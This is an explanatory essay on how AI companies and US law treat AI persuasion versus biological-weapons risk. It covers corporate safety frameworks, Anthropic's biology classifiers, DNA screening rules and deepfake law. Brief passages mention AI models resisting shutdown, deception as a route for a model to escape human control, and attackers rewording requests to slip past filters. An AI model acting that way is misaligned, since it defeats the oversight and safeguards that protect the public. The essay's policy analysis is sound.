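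In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of capabilities it tracks. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk passes five tests. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not pass all five, but did not say which tests it fails. The last two columns of the table are a guess at how the tests apply.

| Test | Biological weapons | Persuasion |
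|---|---|---|
| There is a plausible path to severe harm | Yes, by helping a novice make a known weapon | Less clear, since many people have to act on what they hear |
| Tests can track the danger | Partly | Partly, since experiments measure opinions but not harm |
| The harm is severe | Yes | Seldom |
| It was impossible with the tools of 2021 | Perhaps, for novices | Doubtful for propaganda, more likely for millions of personal conversations |
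| The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy | Yes | Usually not, though nobody reruns a lost election |

The third test, severity, is probably decisive. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A foreign government could swing an election without causing either.

OpenAI argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, such as standards for labelling AI-made content. It said it would rely on its rules against political manipulation, campaigning and lobbying, and on investigating users who break them.

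Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the update. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of Brookings said it ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought OpenAI's approach reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and much more ambiguous than help with a weapon.

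Mowshowitz has a better objection, which concerns the new framework's list of "research categories". OpenAI uses this list for capabilities that fail the five tests but could still contribute to severe harm, and it includes nuclear weapons. When Mowshowitz asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to assess the decision, it recommended restoring persuasion at least to this list. The suggestion is sensible and would have been easy for OpenAI to adopt, though a chatbot's opinion carries little weight.

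Terms of service govern what customers do, but some of the risk comes from how the company trains its models. In the large UK experiment, post-training seems to have made one version of GPT-4o more persuasive than another. A company that doesn't test for persuasion before release could make a model more persuasive without noticing.

### Google adds it

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework, as part of what it called an evidence-based approach to emerging risks. A representative said the company had developed new evaluations, including some with human participants, when asked how it was limiting the danger, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later published its manipulation study.

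The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. A model reaches the framework's manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change a lot.

Google recommends the same level of security against theft for a model that reaches the manipulation threshold as for one that could help with biological weapons, but for different reasons. Defences against some biological weapons are hard to build, so a stolen model could do great damage. Manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself, which Google counts as a reason against security measures that would hold back innovation. Google has also added a lower threshold for weapons that covers significant but not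 severe harm, but it has no such threshold for manipulation.

Google's threshold may make less difference than it seems to, because a chatbot that shifts opinions by ten points has not clearly caused severe harm, and Google decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April version, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

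In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under California's law on advanced AI and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The framework brings harmful manipulation back into OpenAI's written policies, presumably because of the Code, since the California law concerns catastrophes such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has three risk tiers for each of those dangers but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and still prefers to monitor use after release.

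OpenAI's reports on covert operations show that monitoring catches some abuse. But the Code asks companies to decide in advance how much manipulation risk they will accept, and it's hard to see how OpenAI can do that without a scale for measuring it. EU law has made OpenAI name manipulation as a risk again, though the way the company measures it hasn't visibly changed much so far.

### Filters and restricted models in biology

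Companies have gone much further in biology, where they alter or withhold their products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Small AI systems called classifiers check for restricted requests and harmful answers. When a classifier flags one, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead.

Anthropic's reason was that Fable 5 could outperform experts at some complex biological tasks and might give weapon-makers help they couldn't get elsewhere. But harmless and harmful work can look the same. Manufacturers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started with a toxic part of snake venom.

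On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a retrained classifier had reduced these switches by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in more detail, and had consulted outside experts. People should now have far less trouble when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or biology homework.

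Professional biologists gained much less. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic is thus keeping its best widely available model from many of the people who develop medicines, although it talks more hopefully about AI and medicine than any other company.

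Anthropic also faced commercial pressure to loosen the filters. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

The companies are turning to managed access for specialists, much as the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed for biological models. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology filters. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, to selected institutions in April 2026, and eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Buying a subscription isn't enough, because OpenAI has to approve the users (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind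 for life sciences research*). One condition in OpenAI's *Request access*, the form for the earlier trial, was that an organisation was doing legitimate scientific research.

These schemes help established laboratories most. They also depend on judging which users are legitimate. That is fairly easy in biology, where a university or drug company can show what it does, but it would be much harder for OpenAI to decide which political campaigns are legitimate enough to have a persuasive chatbot.

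### Missed misuse and blocked research

Suppose, for illustration, that a model receives a million biology requests a week, 100 of them from people who want to make a weapon. The table compares three possible filters.

| | Strict filter | Looser filter | More accurate filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests stopped | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 20% | 3% | 3% |
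| Harmful requests that get through | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 199,980 | 29,997 | 29,997 |

Weapon-makers are so rare that nearly everyone the filter blocks is innocent. Even the more accurate filter blocks about 300 harmless requests for every harmful one.

Each week, the looser filter would allow about 170,000 harmless requests that the strict one blocks, but it would also miss four more harmful ones. That is about 42,500 harmless requests allowed for each extra miss. If blocking a harmless request wastes $2 of somebody's time, the strict filter costs about $85,000 for each additional harmful request it stops. If an attack would do $1 trillion of damage and one missed request in a million leads to an attack, each miss has an expected cost of $1 million, and the strict filter is worth having. If the chance is one in 100 million, the expected cost is $10,000 and the looser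 filter is better. Nobody knows the real probability, and an attacker who can keep rewording a request will get past any of these filters more often than one would expect from the percentages.

Anthropic describes its August change as an improvement in accuracy, and it checked that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research. But its announcement gives the fall in switches without a rate of missed misuse, so outsiders can't tell whether the real change is closer to the middle column or the right-hand one.

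A filter for manipulation would have the same problem, but worse. Google DeepMind's automated judge was unreliable on harder cases, and requests for persuasive writing are common, so the filter would block many innocent people. Its designers would also be unable to agree on how many attacks it had missed.

### Federal rules on biology

The federal government briefly collected information about powerful models. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large, broadly useful model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. Until officials wrote a more precise technical definition, developers had to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological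 sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

The lower threshold made sense because a biological model needs far less computation than a chatbot to become dangerous in its own field. It would have covered Evo 2 and the large version of ESM3, both of which probably fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models. But the small version of ESM3, which anyone can download, would still have fallen below it. The order only required developers to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety tests, and did not require them to get permission to release a model.

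The order set no separate threshold for persuasion. The definition mentioned deception only as a way for a model to escape human control. For AI-made pictures and text, the order mainly called for guidance from officials on labelling and detection.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Evo 2's developers released their model the following month, when the reporting rule no longer existed.

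Federal biosecurity policy has since concentrated on synthetic DNA. On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced a 2024 screening framework with stricter rules, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes. Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy any synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. A supplier must check its customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

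The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and a future president could change it. It also doesn't cover private companies or individuals who take no federal research money, which gives someone planning an attack a strong reason to pay privately.

A Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S.3741), would close most of that gap. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it in January 2026. It would require everyone who sells synthetic DNA or DNA-printing machines to people in the United States to screen orders and verify customers. The bill also provides for detecting split orders, in which a buyer gets harmless-looking pieces of a dangerous sequence from several companies and joins them. Auditors would test suppliers with fake suspicious orders, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages.

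The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and a related House bill, H.R. 10197, has been in committee since August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had passed by mid-November. The House did pass a milder bill on screening standards in July, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). All three bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI is already asking the next Congress for a combined bill.

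The delay comes despite political and industry support. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points to agreement between the parties on national security and to DNA companies that want a legal requirement. Responsible suppliers currently compete with firms that save money by skipping the checks. In June, the heads of major AI companies joined scientists and former officials in an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026). AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that others must operate, but they are right that screening would work whichever model an attacker used, including one with no filters.

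### The Genesis Mission

While Congress considered screening, the government was paying to speed up AI in science. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, instructing the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's large scientific datasets. Researchers will use them to train scientific models and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. The mission aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, and its priorities include biotechnology, nuclear energy and new materials.

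The Genesis Mission is the US policy closest to what people who prefer AlphaFold to chatbots want, because it is publicly funded. But it doesn't separate scientific AI from general-purpose AI. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose general-purpose models the department's laboratories also use.

The order also requires officials to vet the people who use the data and models it covers, and to follow rules on classified information and exports. A biologist at a national laboratory may therefore face stricter checks than a biologist at a private company who downloads Evo 2. The order has no budget of its own, so how much science it produces will depend on what Congress spends each year.

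### Political deepfakes and free speech

States have done most of the lawmaking on AI persuasion. By the end of 2025, more than half of them had laws on deepfakes in elections. Most of these laws require a disclaimer. Texas and Minnesota instead prohibit some deepfakes in a set period before an election. Texas acted first, in 2019. Its law bans making a deepfake video and publishing it within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result.

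Judges have often ruled against laws of this kind when testing them against the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The leading case began with a parody advert in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor said that such videos should be illegal, and in September 2024 he signed a law against materially deceptive election content. The law allowed parody only with a label in letters as large as the largest other text on the screen. The video's creator, Christopher Kohls, sued.

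Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The required label would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 the judge struck the law down. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes, on the separate ground that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that generally prevents states from holding platforms responsible for what their users post.

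In January 2025 a federal judge rejected an early request to suspend Minnesota's law, for reasons that had little to do with whether it is constitutional. One challenger had waited too long to sue, and the law probably didn't cover the labelled parodies made by the other, Kohls.

American courts are suspicious of these laws because the Constitution protects a good deal of false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military honours, which prosecutors had used to charge a man who falsely claimed to have received the Medal of Honor. Several justices reasoned that the usual answer to a lie is to tell the truth. When a law restricts political speech because of its content, the government generally has to prove that the law serves a compelling purpose and that no less restrictive measure would do. In California, Mendez thought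 people could answer deepfakes with more speech. That may work for a famous video, but it doesn't help when a chatbot misleads one voter in private, because nobody else knows there is anything to answer.

It isn't yet clear whether a chatbot's words have the same legal protection as a person's. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech. The mother of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot had brought the suit. If courts eventually treat such output as a product, a company could be liable for a manipulative design without any new law on propaganda.

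### Why biology is easier to regulate

Free speech is only part of the explanation. Some biological information is speech too, and the government would probably face a constitutional challenge if it tried to stop a scientist from publishing a virus's genome. The DNA rules mostly avoid this problem because they regulate the sale of a physical product, and a supplier can refuse an order without anyone judging whether the customer's opinions are true.

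Persuasion has no equivalent material. A campaign can train a small open model to be persuasive and run it on ordinary computers. It still needs a way to reach people, but American law protects many of the routes. Section 230 protects social media platforms, and another federal law forbids broadcasters from censoring adverts by candidates for federal office. Telephone calls are an exception. After the robocall that imitated Joe Biden in 2024, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that its restrictions on robocalls cover AI voices, and fined the political consultant behind the Biden call $6 million.

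The harm is also spread across many people. If a campaign's chatbot changed 5,000 people's votes, most of them would not know it had, and none could easily show a court what they had lost. A politician who appears in a deepfake is a more obvious victim and can sue for defamation, but public figures have to prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. The case would also usually end long after the election.

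Lawmakers have more freedom to regulate speech when they target a specific deception. In 2018 the Supreme Court indicated that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about how and when to vote. A state could apply such a law to a campaign that programmed its chatbot to give out the wrong election date. The law would not cover an ordinary chatbot that gave a voter the wrong date by mistake, because it requires intent to mislead.
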